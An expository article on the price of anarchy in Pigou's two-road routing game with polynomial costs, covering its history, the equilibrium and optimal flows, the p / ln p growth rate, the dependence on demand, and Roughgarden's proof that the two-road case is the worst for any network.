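# The price of anarchy in nonlinear Pigou routing games, and why it grows without bound with the cost exponent

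## The two-road problem and how its inefficiency is measured

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic in which each traveller picks the route with the lowest cost to them, and the cost of a route depends on how many others pick it. These selfish choices do not always minimize the total travel cost. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the total cost under selfish choice divided by the lowest total cost that any assignment of travellers to routes could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choices achieve the lowest total cost, and a ratio of 2 means that the total is twice as high as it could be.

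Two parallel roads between the same two places are enough to push the price of anarchy above 1. A trip on the constant road costs 1 regardless of traffic. A trip on the congestible road costs x^p when the road carries an amount x of traffic. The larger the exponent p, the more abruptly this cost rises as the road nears full load. The network is usually called Pigou's example, after the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who described a similar pair of roads in 1920. With p = 1, the price of anarchy is 4/3. It grows without bound as p rises, and Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives its growth rate as roughly p / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm.

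### Pigou's carts and Knight's trucks

Pigou described the two roads in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. Both lead from A to D, one through B and the other through C. Without intervention, traffic spreads until a typical cart has as much trouble on one road as on the other. Pigou noticed that shifting a few carts from the B road to the C road could spare the remaining B drivers a great deal of trouble while adding only a little on C. A well-chosen tax on the B road would therefore improve on how drivers divide themselves between the roads.

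McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, argues that Pigou wrote this passage, which transport economists often treat as the origin of road pricing, to defend part of an earlier claim about competitive industries. In *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), Pigou had claimed that a competitive industry whose costs rise with its output produces too much, even when its firms do no uncompensated harm to anybody. The American economist Allyn Young objected the following year that when a growing industry bids up the price of land, the extra rent is a transfer from one person to another and uses up no resources. By 1920 Pigou had conceded the point for rising input prices. He maintained his claim for industries with diminishing returns, in which each further dose of labour and capital yields less than the one before, and used the two roads to illustrate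 that case.

McDonald's evidence comes mostly from the passage's context. Pigou placed it in a discussion that assumes there are no uncompensated harms, and his long list of such harms elsewhere in the book includes London's smoke but not its traffic. This evidence is fairly convincing, and it also shows a flaw in Pigou's example, which depends on carts on the B road harming one another without compensation even though his argument had ruled out such harms.

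The American economist Frank Knight made that criticism persuasive in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924). He replaced the carts with trucks and supposed that one road is broad enough for all the traffic that might use it but poorly surfaced, while the other is much better but narrow. Trucks crowd onto the narrow road until congestion makes it no more profitable than the broad one, and each additional truck slows all the others. Knight attributed the waste to the lack of an owner, not to diminishing returns, and argued that a private owner would charge the right toll.

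Knight also simplified the example. In Pigou's version, extra carts make the C road slightly worse. Knight's broad road never gets worse, so a truck that moves onto it speeds up the trucks it leaves behind and slows down nobody. The modern model uses Knight's constant road, although the example is named after Pigou.

Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition, so students who learned from the fourth edition of 1932 did not encounter them. When the economists Howard Ellis and William Fellner restated the controversy in 1943, they sided with Knight and added that the example had never fitted Pigou's own position. The example returned in the 1950s through transport economics. McDonald credits the revival to A. A. Walters, who used the two roads in a 1954 survey of motor taxation to argue for a charge on congested roads, though he cited the wrong book by Pigou as their source. The reason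 for the timing is less clear, but McDonald guesses that a widely used graduate reader contributed by reprinting Knight's article in 1952.

The problem is older than any of these economists. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) lists an 1841 work by J. G. Kohl as an earlier treatment of route choice on two congested roads.

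### What selfish travellers do

The modern version treats traffic as a continuous quantity. The total amount to be routed is the demand r, which equals 1 in the basic example. If an amount x takes the congestible road, the remaining 1 − x takes the constant road. The game is nonatomic, meaning that it has so many players that each one alone has a negligible effect on x. Cars on a highway system and packets on a large communication network come close to this description.

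In the linear case, p = 1, a trip on the congestible road costs x. If traffic starts out evenly divided, a trip costs 1 on the constant road and 1/2 on the congestible road, so anyone on the constant road would do better to switch. The same is true at every x below 1, because the congestible road still costs less. At x = 1, everyone is on the congestible road and both roads cost 1, so no traveller can lower their own cost by switching. A split of traffic with this property is called an equilibrium flow.

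The British traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop stated the general condition in 1952, which is why many authors speak of a Wardrop equilibrium. In the wording that Boyce and colleagues quote, the journey times on all routes in use are equal, and less than a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. The modern definition relaxes "less than" to "no greater than". The two-road example satisfies only the relaxed form, because its unused road takes as long as the road everybody uses.

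Wardrop's second criterion is that the average journey time is as low as possible. His two criteria describe the two splits being compared, the one drivers settle into and the one a central controller would choose.

### What the best split looks like

To compare the two, one needs a measure of how well the whole population does. The usual choice is the total cost, the sum of all travellers' costs. On the two roads with p = 1 it is

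C(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The first term is the traffic on the congestible road times the cost per traveller there, and the second is the same product for the constant road. At equilibrium, x = 1, so the total cost is 1.

If an amount e of traffic moves from the congestible road to the constant road, the cost to each traveller who moves stays at 1. The cost to each of the 1 − e who stay falls from 1 to 1 − e, so the total saving is e(1 − e). This is largest at e = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The optimal flow, the split with the lowest total cost, therefore sends half the traffic down each road, at a total cost of 3/4.

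Splitting the travellers evenly makes none of them worse off than at equilibrium. Half still have a cost of 1, and the other half have a cost of 1/2. But the split is not stable, because the first few travellers to switch from the constant road to the other would lower their cost by almost 1/2.

The gap between the two flows comes from a cost that travellers impose without bearing it. The marginal cost of a road is the increase in total cost caused by one more unit of traffic on it. For a road on which a trip costs c(x), the travellers together pay x · c(x), and the derivative of this is

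c(x) + x · c′(x).

The first term is the additional traveller's own cost. The second is the externality, which is the total increase in other travellers' costs, c′(x) for each of the x travellers already on the road. On the congestible road with p = 1, both terms equal x, so the marginal cost is 2x and half of it is externality. On the constant road, the externality is zero and the marginal cost is 1.

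| With p = 1 and r = 1 | Equilibrium flow | Optimal flow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the congestible road | 1 | 1/2 |
| Traffic on the constant road | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cost of a trip on the congestible road | 1 | 1/2 |
| Marginal cost of the congestible road | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal cost of the constant road | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 1 | 3/4 |

At equilibrium, either road costs a traveller 1, so no one has a reason to switch. Counting the delay to others, however, the marginal cost is 2 on the congestible road and 1 on the other. The optimal flow makes the marginal costs equal, which here means 2x = 1. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, explain the inefficiency of equilibrium in general the same way, saying that users do not bear the costs they impose on others. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, says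 less formally that selfish users keep crowding onto a road that is useful in moderation until congestion makes it useless.

Wardrop had already derived the rule of equal marginal costs in 1952 for a set of parallel routes. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press brought out as a book the following year, extended it to whole road networks, where it applies to the routes in use between each origin and destination. Their other result was less obvious. They found that the equilibrium flow, too, is the solution of a minimisation problem, although no traveller in the model is trying to minimise anything except their own cost. On the two roads with p = 1, the quantity is

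x²/2 + (1 − x).

Its slope is x − 1, which is negative for x below 1, so the minimum is at the equilibrium, x = 1. The total cost differs from this expression only by having x² instead of x²/2, so selfish traffic behaves as if it were minimising a sum that counts only half of the congestion cost. Boyce and colleagues regard this reformulation as an enormous advance. It also let later researchers predict traffic on real networks by using a computer to solve a standard type of optimisation problem.

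### Putting a number on the waste

Economists from Pigou to Walters wanted to know whether selfish route choice is wasteful and what charge would correct it. The practice of measuring that waste by the worst possible ratio between the equilibrium and the optimum came from computer science, where researchers routinely judge an approximate method by how far its result can fall short of the best one. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou applied this measure to selfish behaviour in a simple load-balancing game, and Papadimitriou later named it the "price of anarchy".

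The definition is the total cost at equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum. Where a game has several equilibria of different cost, the worst one counts. That clause makes no difference in nonatomic routing games. Roughgarden proves that each of them has at least one equilibrium flow and that all its equilibrium flows have the same total cost, provided that the cost of each road varies continuously with its traffic and never falls as traffic grows. For the linear two-road example the price of anarchy is

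1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3,

so selfish travellers spend a third more than they have to.

The ratio depends on the demand r as well as the shape of the cost function. With p = 1 and r at most 1/2, the optimal and selfish flows both put everyone on the congestible road, and the ratio is 1. Above that level, the optimal flow keeps 1/2 on the congestible road and sends the rest to the constant road, for a total cost of r − 1/4. Selfish travellers all use the congestible road until it carries 1, so between r = 1/2 and r = 1 their total cost is r², and the ratio rises from 1 to 4/3. Beyond r = 1, the additional travellers use the constant road in both flows. The difference in total cost stays at 1/4 while both totals grow, so the ratio falls, reaching 8/7 at r = 2. The usual choice of r = 1 is therefore the worst case for these two roads, as it is just enough traffic to raise the congestible road's cost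 to that of the constant road.

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size, so long as the cost of every road has the linear form ax + b with a and b not negative. Correa and colleagues call the result a "welcome surprise", since economists had long known that equilibrium is inefficient. But Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that with no restriction on how steeply costs may rise, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large.

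The two-road example suggests why the price of anarchy grows with the exponent. Replacing x with x^p on the congestible road doesn't change the equilibrium. Everyone still takes that road at a cost of 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. But moving a few travellers to the constant road helps much more when p is large. Moving a tenth of the traffic lowers the total cost from 1 to 0.91 when p = 1, and to about 0.41 when p = 10, even though a tenth is not the optimal amount. Calculating the price of anarchy for a given p requires finding the optimal amount.

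## The exact solution when the cost is a power of the traffic

The total cost at equilibrium is 1 for every exponent p, so the price of anarchy rises with p only because the total cost of the optimal flow falls.

### The optimal split

Suppose that x travellers stay on the congestible road and the other 1 − x move to the constant road. Those who move still have a cost of 1, just as at equilibrium. Those who stay have a cost of x^p, so each of them saves 1 − x^p. Compared with the equilibrium, the total saving is

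x(1 − x^p) = x − x^(p+1).

This is the number of people who gain, times what each of them gains. Moving more people away raises the gain per person but leaves fewer people to enjoy it. The slope of the saving is 1 − (p + 1)x^p, which is positive for small x and negative for x near 1, so the saving is largest where

(p + 1)x^p = 1.

The left-hand side is the marginal cost of the congestible road and the right-hand side is that of the constant road, so this is the rule of equal marginal costs again. Solving it gives the optimal amount of traffic on the congestible road:

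x* = (p + 1)^(−1/p).

At that load, a trip on the congestible road costs 1/(p + 1), and each traveller there saves p/(p + 1). Multiplying by x* gives the largest possible saving, k:

k = p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p).

The optimal flow therefore has a total cost of 1 − k, and the price of anarchy is 1/(1 − k). As p grows, k approaches 1 and the optimal cost approaches 0. Roughgarden and Tardos used this example to show that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large.

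For p = 4, the condition is 5x^4 = 1, so x* is about 0.669. About a third of the travellers move to the constant road, and everyone else's trip cost falls from 1 to 1/5. The total cost is 0.134 for those who stay plus 0.331 for those who move, or 0.465. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.465, or about 2.15.

For p = 100, the best split moves only 4.5% of the travellers off the congestible road, and a trip on that road then costs 1/101. The total cost is 0.0546, of which 0.0095 comes from those who stay and 0.0451 from those who move. The total cost under selfish choice is 18.3 times as high.

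| Exponent p | Share moved to the constant road | Trip cost on the congestible road at the optimum | Total cost at the optimum | Price of anarchy | p / ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 | undefined |
| 2 | 42% | 0.333 | 0.615 | 1.626 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.200 | 0.465 | 2.151 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.091 | 0.285 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.0099 | 0.0546 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
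| 1000 | 0.7% | 0.0010 | 0.0079 | 127 | 145 |

The price of anarchy rises with every increase in p, including fractional ones. Roughgarden verifies this with a derivative, but it also follows from the formula for the saving. For any fixed split with x between 0 and 1, x^(p+1) shrinks as p grows, so that split saves more. The best split for the larger p saves at least as much as this one does.

In the bottom rows of the table, the price of anarchy grows sevenfold from p = 100 to p = 1000, while the share of the equilibrium cost that a planner could save rises only from 94.5% to 99.2%. The equilibrium cost is 1 in both cases. The ratio grows so much because its denominator, the cost of the best split, approaches zero. Most of the possible saving is already available at p = 10, where the best split saves 72% of the equilibrium cost and the price of anarchy is only 3.5.

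### Where p / ln p comes from

To find the growth rate, it helps to write the optimal cost as the sum of what the two groups of travellers pay:

1 − k = (1 − x*) + x*/(p + 1).

The 1 − x* travellers on the constant road pay 1 each, and the x* travellers on the congestible road pay 1/(p + 1) each. Now x* equals exp(−u) with u = ln(p + 1)/p, and u is small when p is large. For small u, 1 − exp(−u) is close to u, so the constant road accounts for a cost of about ln(p + 1)/p. The congestible road accounts for about 1/p, because x* is close to 1. Together,

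optimal cost ≈ (1 + ln(p + 1))/p, and price of anarchy ≈ p/(1 + ln(p + 1)).

Two standard inequalities turn this into a proof. For positive u, 1 − exp(−u) is less than u, and x*/(p + 1) is less than 1/p. The optimal cost is therefore below (1 + ln(p + 1))/p, and the price of anarchy is above p/(1 + ln(p + 1)). In the other direction, 1 − exp(−u) is at least u − u²/2, so the relative error in replacing it by u is at most u/2. This error vanishes as p grows, as does the relative error in replacing x*/(p + 1) by 1/p. Since (1 + ln(p + 1))/ln p tends to 1, the price of anarchy divided by p / ln p also tends to 1. This is slightly stronger than the usual statement that the price of anarchy is Θ(p / ln p), which means only that it stays between two constant multiples of p / ln p.

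The price of anarchy approaches p / ln p very slowly, because the 1 in the denominator matters until ln p is much larger than 1. It is 84% of p / ln p at p = 100, 88% at p = 1000 and only 93% at a million. It reaches 99% when ln p is about 99, or p is about 10^43. For small exponents, p / ln p is not a useful guide. It has the same value at p = 2 and p = 4, while the true ratio rises from 1.63 to 2.15. Keeping the 1 gives a much better approximation, with values of 17.8 at p = 100 and 126.4 at p = 1000.

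The logarithm arises because the cost of a trip on the congestible road falls roughly exponentially as traffic leaves it. If an amount m leaves, a trip there costs (1 − m)^p, which is roughly exp(−pm) when m is small. Each additional 1/p of the traffic that leaves therefore divides the trip cost by about 2.7. Reducing that cost from 1 to 1/(p + 1) takes ln(p + 1) such steps, so about ln(p + 1)/p of the traffic has to leave. Everyone who leaves incurs a cost of 1, and for large p these few people account for most of the remaining total cost. At p = 100, the 4.5% of traffic on the constant road accounts for 83% of the total.

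A simpler argument gives an upper limit of p + 1, which comes close to ignoring these people. The quantity that selfish traffic behaves as if it were minimising is, for a general exponent,

x^(p+1)/(p + 1) + (1 − x).

The potential function adds the full cost of the constant road to 1/(p + 1) of the cost of the congestible road, so it never exceeds the total cost. Its minimum is 1/(p + 1), reached at equilibrium. The optimal flow must therefore have a total cost of at least 1/(p + 1), so the price of anarchy is at most p + 1. Roughgarden and Tardos use this argument for larger networks too. On the two roads, the travellers who stay on the congestible road at the optimum have a combined cost of almost exactly 1/(p + 1), so p + 1 is about what the price of anarchy would be if the diverted travellers had no cost. For p = 100 the bound is 101, but the true price of anarchy is only 18.3. The proofs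 of this bound and of a lower bound of order p / ln p are short enough that *Algorithmic Game Theory*, a course handout by Feige, Krauthgamer and Naor (2008), includes them as a homework problem.

### Why moving a few people helps so much

The marginal cost (p + 1)x^p is the sum of the traveller's own cost, x^p, and an externality, p·x^p, which is the cost the traveller imposes on others. With p = 100, a traveller who takes the congestible road at equilibrium bears a cost of 1 and adds 100 to the combined cost of everyone else.

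That makes the first few moves to the constant road very valuable. At equilibrium both roads have a cost of 1, so a driver who moves is no worse off, and the move reduces the others' total cost by p per unit of traffic moved.

| Share moved to the constant road | Total cost, p = 4 | Total cost, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.961 | 0.372 |
| 2% | 0.924 | 0.150 |
| 4.5% | 0.839 | 0.055 |
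| 10% | 0.690 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.528 | 0.200 |
| 33% | 0.465 | 0.330 |

With p = 100, moving 1% of the traffic removes almost two thirds of the total cost. Beyond 4.5% there is hardly any congestion left to relieve, and each additional person who moves adds about 1 to the total. With p = 4, the gains come more gradually, and the planner has to move many more people to achieve them.

For both p = 4 and p = 100, a planner who moves half or twice the optimal number of people still brings the total cost well below the equilibrium cost of 1. For p = 100, the total is 0.122 with half the optimal number and 0.090 with twice the optimal number, so moving too many people is better than moving too few. For p = 4, moving too few is better, with totals of 0.57 for half and 0.67 for twice the optimal number.

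As in the linear case, the optimal split makes nobody worse off than at equilibrium. But the costs become very unequal as p grows, since a trip on the constant road costs p + 1 times as much as one on the congestible road, or 5 times as much for p = 4 and 101 times as much for p = 100. If the same people travel every day, they could even out the costs by taking turns on the constant road. With p = 100, each would use it about one day in 22 and have an average cost of 0.055.

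The split is again unstable without enforcement, and the first travellers to switch back now lower their cost by p/(p + 1). With p = 100, these early switchers do little harm. When the congestible road carries 99% of the traffic, a trip on it still costs only 0.37, so the remaining 1% also have good reason to switch. When they do, the total cost rises from 0.37 to 1.

### Other levels of demand

These figures assume a demand of 1. For a general demand r, the pattern is the same as in the linear case, except that the optimal flow starts using the constant road when the congestible road carries x* instead of 1/2. From that point on, the optimal cost is r − k, so each additional unit of demand adds 1.

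| Demand r | Total cost at equilibrium | Total cost at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to x* | r^(p+1) | r^(p+1) | 1 |
| From x* to 1 | r^(p+1) | r − k | r^(p+1)/(r − k) |
| Above 1 | r | r − k | r/(r − k) |

The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost always peaks at r = 1. Between x* and 1, the equilibrium cost grows at a relative rate of (p + 1)/r and the optimal cost at a relative rate of 1/(r − k). The equilibrium cost grows faster when (p + 1)(r − k) > r, which simplifies to r > x* because k = x*·p/(p + 1). The ratio therefore rises throughout this range. For r > 1, it equals 1 + k/(r − k), which falls as r grows.

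The ratio rises smoothly from 1 at x*, the demand at which the optimal flow starts using the constant road, but has a sharp corner at its peak. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) shows that, in networks with a single origin and destination and under mild conditions on the cost functions, the price of anarchy varies smoothly with demand wherever the equilibrium cost of a trip does. On the two roads, that cost is r^p up to a demand of 1 and then stays at 1, so the only corner is at r = 1, where the constant road becomes as good as the other.

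When all costs have the linear form ax + b, Cominetti and colleagues also prove that the maximum falls at a demand where the set of cheapest routes at equilibrium changes. They give counterexamples showing that some of their results fail for general costs, but on the two roads the maximum is at such a demand for every p. In networks with many origins and destinations, demand is a list of numbers, and corners can occur along curves and surfaces. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) prove in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that the demands at which the ratio fails to be smooth have measure zero, so a randomly drawn demand is almost surely not one of them.

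Cominetti and colleagues show that, with linear costs, the optimal flow at demand r is half the equilibrium flow at demand 2r. This result also extends to the two roads with cost x^p, where the optimal flow at demand r is x* times the equilibrium flow at demand r/x*. It holds because the marginal cost of the congestible road at load x equals the ordinary cost of a trip at the heavier load x/x*.

How sharp the peak is depends heavily on the exponent:

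| Demand r | Price of anarchy, p = 4 | Price of anarchy, p = 100 | Limit as p grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 8.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 18.3 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 2.13 | 15.6 | 101 |
| 1.10 | 1.95 | 7.12 | 11 |
| 1.50 | 1.55 | 2.70 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 2 |

With p = 4, the ratio changes little near its peak, staying above 1.6 when demand is 10% higher or lower. With p = 100, a demand 1% below the peak cuts the ratio by more than half, and at 5% below, selfish choice is optimal. The ratio falls more slowly above the peak, where it stays at least half its peak value up to a demand of about 1.06.

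The last column of the table shows how the ratio changes when demand stays fixed and p grows. For r above 1, the ratio is r/(r − k), and k is always less than 1, so the ratio never exceeds r/(r − 1). At r = 1.1, for example, it stays below 11 for every p. For r below 1, the ratio returns to exactly 1 once p is large enough for x* to reach r, because the congestible road then has so little congestion that the optimum leaves all traffic on it. At r = 0.9, the ratio rises to about 1.7 near p = 8 and is back at 1 from p = 34 onwards. The price of anarchy therefore grows without bound only if r equals 1, the demand at which the two roads cost the same, or moves ever closer to 1 as p grows.

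For a fixed exponent, the ratio is close to 1 at both extremes of demand. It is exactly 1 up to x*, and for large r it exceeds 1 by only about k/r. Both facts are instances of theorems about larger networks. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ratio is 1 at low enough demand if each origin-destination pair has a single best route when the roads are empty. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini, 2016) proves that with one origin and one destination the ratio tends to 1 in heavy traffic if the cost of at least one route stays bounded, as it does on the constant road. At equilibrium no traveler's cost exceeds 1, so the total cost is at most r. The optimal total is not much lower when demand is very large, because the congestible road can take only a small part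 of the traffic.

The absolute waste, however, stays at k for every demand above 1. We can also express it as lost capacity, since a planner could route a demand of 1 + k at a total cost of 1, the same total cost that selfish routing has for a demand of 1. For p = 4 this is 53% more traffic, and for p = 100 it is 95% more. Unlike the price of anarchy, this measure is bounded, because k is always less than 1. Roughgarden and Tardos prove the same bound for every network with continuous costs that never fall as traffic grows. In these networks, the total cost of selfish routing never exceeds that of an optimal flow with twice the traffic.

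### How special the worst case is

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues write that the worst cases typically need "delicately tuned traffic loads and costs". On the two roads, the load does need delicate tuning when p is large, because demand has to be within a few per cent of the value at which the price of anarchy peaks. The costs need much less tuning. With p = 100 and demand 1, the price of anarchy is 18.3 when the constant road costs 1, 10.4 when it costs 2 and 16.4 when it costs 1/2. It stays high because x^100 passes through 1/2, 1 and 2 at nearly the same amount of traffic, so changing the constant cost by a factor of two hardly moves the demand at which the roads tie.

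The price of anarchy can reach 1/(1 − k) at any demand r. If the constant road costs r^p, the two roads cost the same when all the traffic takes the congestible one. All costs are then r^p times what they were in the original game, so the optimal share on the congestible road is still x* and the price of anarchy is unchanged. Roughgarden uses this fact to calculate the worst case for polynomial costs. It is compatible with the earlier result that the ratio's excess over 1 disappears in light and heavy traffic, because that result holds the network fixed as demand changes, whereas here the constant road's cost changes with demand.

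If demand varies instead of sitting at the peak, the typical ratio is much lower than the maximum. The average of r/(r − k) over all demands between 1 and 2 is

1 + k·ln((2 − k)/(1 − k)).

The average ratio is 3.8 for p = 100, where the peak is 18.3, and 5.8 for p = 1000, where the peak is 127. The average also grows without bound, but only like the logarithm of the peak. Friedman (2004), in *Genericity and congestion control in selfish routing*, allows the worst possible networks and cost functions but excludes a small set of demands. He bounds the remaining losses by the logarithm of a parameter he calls the network's criticality factor, and concludes that typical losses should be small. The two-road game supports a weaker version of this conclusion, since an average ratio of 3.8 is small only compared with the peak.

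There is another condition for unbounded growth, and the formula x^p hides it. A trip on the congestible road costs nothing when the road is empty, whereas real roads take time to drive even without traffic. The Bureau of Public Roads formula, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call the golden standard for urban networks, has the form a + bx^4, where a is the travel time on the empty road. To see the effect on the two roads, let a trip on the congestible road cost

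a + (1 − a)x^p,

with a between 0 and 1. At a demand of 1 the roads still tie, so everyone still takes the congestible road at a cost of 1. If x travellers stay there, each of them saves (1 − a)(1 − x^p), which is the old saving multiplied by 1 − a. The best split is therefore still x*, and the price of anarchy becomes

1/(1 − (1 − a)k).

If the variable road, when empty, takes half as long as the constant road, the price of anarchy for p = 4 falls from 2.15 to 1.37. Because k is less than 1, the ratio is now at most 1/a for every exponent. An empty-road time of only a tenth of the constant road's time lowers the ratio for p = 100 from 18.3 to 6.7, and keeps it below 10 for every p.

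## Why no larger network does worse

A city has thousands of roads, and drivers on one trip delay drivers on quite different ones, so one might expect selfish choice to waste more there than on two parallel roads. Roughgarden proved that the worst case is no worse. If the cost of every road is a polynomial in its traffic, with degree at most p and no negative coefficients, then the price of anarchy is at most

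1/(1 − k), where k = p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p),

which is its exact value on the two roads. The network can have any layout, any demand and any number of origins and destinations.

### An easy bound of p + 1

Each road has its own cost function c and carries an amount f of traffic at equilibrium and an amount g at the optimum. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads. The total cost over all roads is Σ f·c(f) at equilibrium and Σ g·c(g) at the optimum.

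The potential function extends to any network the quantity that traffic on the two roads behaves as if it were minimising. For a flow f it is

Φ(f) = Σ ∫₀^f c(y) dy.

The potential is the total cost travellers would bear if they joined each road one at a time and each bore only the road's cost at the moment of joining. Shifting a little traffic from one route to another changes the potential by the amount shifted times the difference between the two routes' costs. The potential is therefore lowest exactly when nobody can gain by switching, which is the equilibrium.

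With C for the total cost, the bound of p + 1 that Roughgarden and Tardos found comes from three comparisons:

C(f) ≤ (p + 1)·Φ(f) ≤ (p + 1)·Φ(g) ≤ (p + 1)·C(g).

The total cost of a flow is at most p + 1 times its potential, because a cost term ay^i contributes af^(i+1) to the total cost and af^(i+1)/(i + 1) to the potential, and i is at most p. The equilibrium flow minimises the potential, so its potential is no higher than the optimal flow's. Costs never fall as traffic grows, so travellers who join a road early face a cost no higher than the final one, and the potential of a flow is therefore at most its total cost.

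On the two roads with p = 100, the four quantities are 1, 1, 4.56 and 5.51. Most of the slack is in the second comparison, because the potential includes the constant road's cost in full and so rises steeply when a planner diverts 4.5% of the traffic. The bound is too high by a factor of (p + 1)(1 − k), which is about 1 + ln(p + 1) for large p and accounts for the missing logarithm.

No other network removes the slack entirely. If the second comparison were an equality, the optimal flow would also minimise the potential, so it would be an equilibrium and the price of anarchy would be 1. But this argument doesn't exclude a network whose price of anarchy lies between p / ln p and p + 1. Roughgarden needed a different method to rule that out.

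### The Pigou bound

The new method starts from the worst that two roads can do. Take any cost function c and any demand r, and let the constant road cost c(r). The two roads then tie when all the traffic is on the congestible one, so that is an equilibrium, with total cost r·c(r). If only x travellers stay there, the total cost is x·c(x) + (r − x)·c(r). For a given class of cost functions, the Pigou bound α is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of

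r·c(r) / [x·c(x) + (r − x)·c(r)]

over all functions c in the class, all demands r and all x. Values of x above r never make the ratio larger than 1.

If the class includes the constant functions, these two-road examples are permitted networks, so the worst price of anarchy is at least α. Proving that it is also at most α is harder.

### The equilibrium inequality

Imagine freezing the cost of every road at its equilibrium value c(f), so that it no longer responds to traffic. At these fixed prices, the equilibrium flow is the cheapest way to get everyone to their destinations:

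Σ f·c(f) ≤ Σ g·c(f).

At equilibrium, each traveller already uses a lowest-cost route. The flow g takes the same travellers between the same places, so if the cost of each road is held at its equilibrium value, the total cost of g is at least that of the equilibrium flow. The traffic researcher M. J. Smith proved this inequality in 1979. It relies on each traveller being too small to change the costs by switching routes, and the theorem fails for finitely many players.

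### The proof

Applying the definition of the Pigou bound to a single road, with r = f and x = g, and rearranging gives

g·c(g) ≥ f·c(f)/α + (g − f)·c(f).

Adding this up over all roads and then using the equilibrium inequality completes the proof:

C(g) = Σ g·c(g)

≥ C(f)/α + Σ (g − f)·c(f)

≥ C(f)/α.

The last step drops a sum that is at least zero by the equilibrium inequality. So C(f) is at most α times C(g) in any network. Roughgarden's first proof was much longer, and he credits the computer scientist Amir Ronen with the simplification.

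The layout of the network matters only in the equilibrium inequality, which holds for every layout. In the road-by-road inequality, traffic that leaves a road moves to an imaginary parallel road with constant cost c(f). In the actual network, that traffic moves to other existing roads. The equilibrium inequality guarantees that, at equilibrium costs, using those roads costs at least as much in total as using the imaginary ones, and extra traffic cannot lower their costs.

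Braess's paradox illustrates the proof on a larger network. Travellers go from s to t through either v or w. The roads from s to v and from w to t cost x, and those from s to w and from v to t always cost 1. With a demand of 1, half the travellers take each route, and everyone has a cost of 3/2. If a free road is added from v to w, all the travellers switch to the route s–v–w–t, because a road with cost x never costs more than 1, and everyone's cost rises to 2. The best flow does not use the new road, so the price of anarchy is 2 ÷ (3/2), or 4/3.

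That is the same ratio as on the two roads with p = 1, and the proof shows why. In the optimal flow, half the equilibrium traffic on each road with cost x moves to a road that costs exactly 1, which was the equilibrium cost of the road it left. The constant-cost roads imagined in the proof therefore exist in this network, and every inequality in the proof becomes an equality.

Roughgarden points out that the theorem also limits how much harm a new road can do. The old equilibrium flow is still possible after the road opens, so the new total cost is at most α times the old one. With linear costs α is 4/3, and Braess's network is the worst case because its new road raises the total cost by exactly that factor.

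### The bound for polynomial costs

When c(x) = ax^p, changing a or the demand r only rescales the costs, so the ratio stays the same. The Pigou bound therefore equals the price of anarchy of the original two-road game, 1/(1 − k).

Polynomials with several terms do not raise the bound. A road with cost a + bx^4 is equivalent to two roads in a row with costs a and bx^4. Replacing every road with such a chain leaves all route costs unchanged and gives every road a single-power cost. Since the ratio for a single power rises with the exponent, the highest power permitted determines the bound. For the degree-4 polynomials that traffic engineers use, the bound is 2.151.

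The worst case does not require a constant-cost road. Roughgarden shows that a planner can imitate one with many parallel roads that each cost c(r) when empty. Diverted traffic spread over enough of these roads hardly raises their cost. If no function in the class has the right empty-road cost, chains of roads can approximate it as closely as desired. The construction requires only that the class include at least one road with a positive cost when empty.

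### Weaker assumptions

Roughgarden's theorem originally required c to be differentiable and x·c(x) to be convex. He used marginal costs to bound the cost of the optimal flow, and without these conditions a flow with equal marginal costs need not be optimal. Most cost functions used in practice satisfy both conditions, but one that jumps almost in a step does not.

Correa and colleagues removed both conditions. They work with the largest value β of

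x·(c(r) − c(x)) / (r·c(r)),

which is the largest share of the equilibrium cost that rerouting can save on two roads. For the cost x^p it equals k. The definition involves no derivatives, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β) for any continuous costs that never fall as traffic grows. The proof even extends to costs that jump, provided that a road's cost at the jump itself is the lower value and that the equilibrium in question is one that minimises the potential.

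Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses illustrate β in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games* by drawing the equilibrium cost of a road as a rectangle of width r and height c(r). The saving is a smaller rectangle that shares its upper left corner and has its lower right corner on the graph of c. When the graph is a straight line through the origin, the largest such rectangle fills a quarter of the big one, so β = 1/4 and the bound is 4/3. The graph of x^100 stays near zero until x is almost 1, so the small rectangle can fill 94.5% of the big one.

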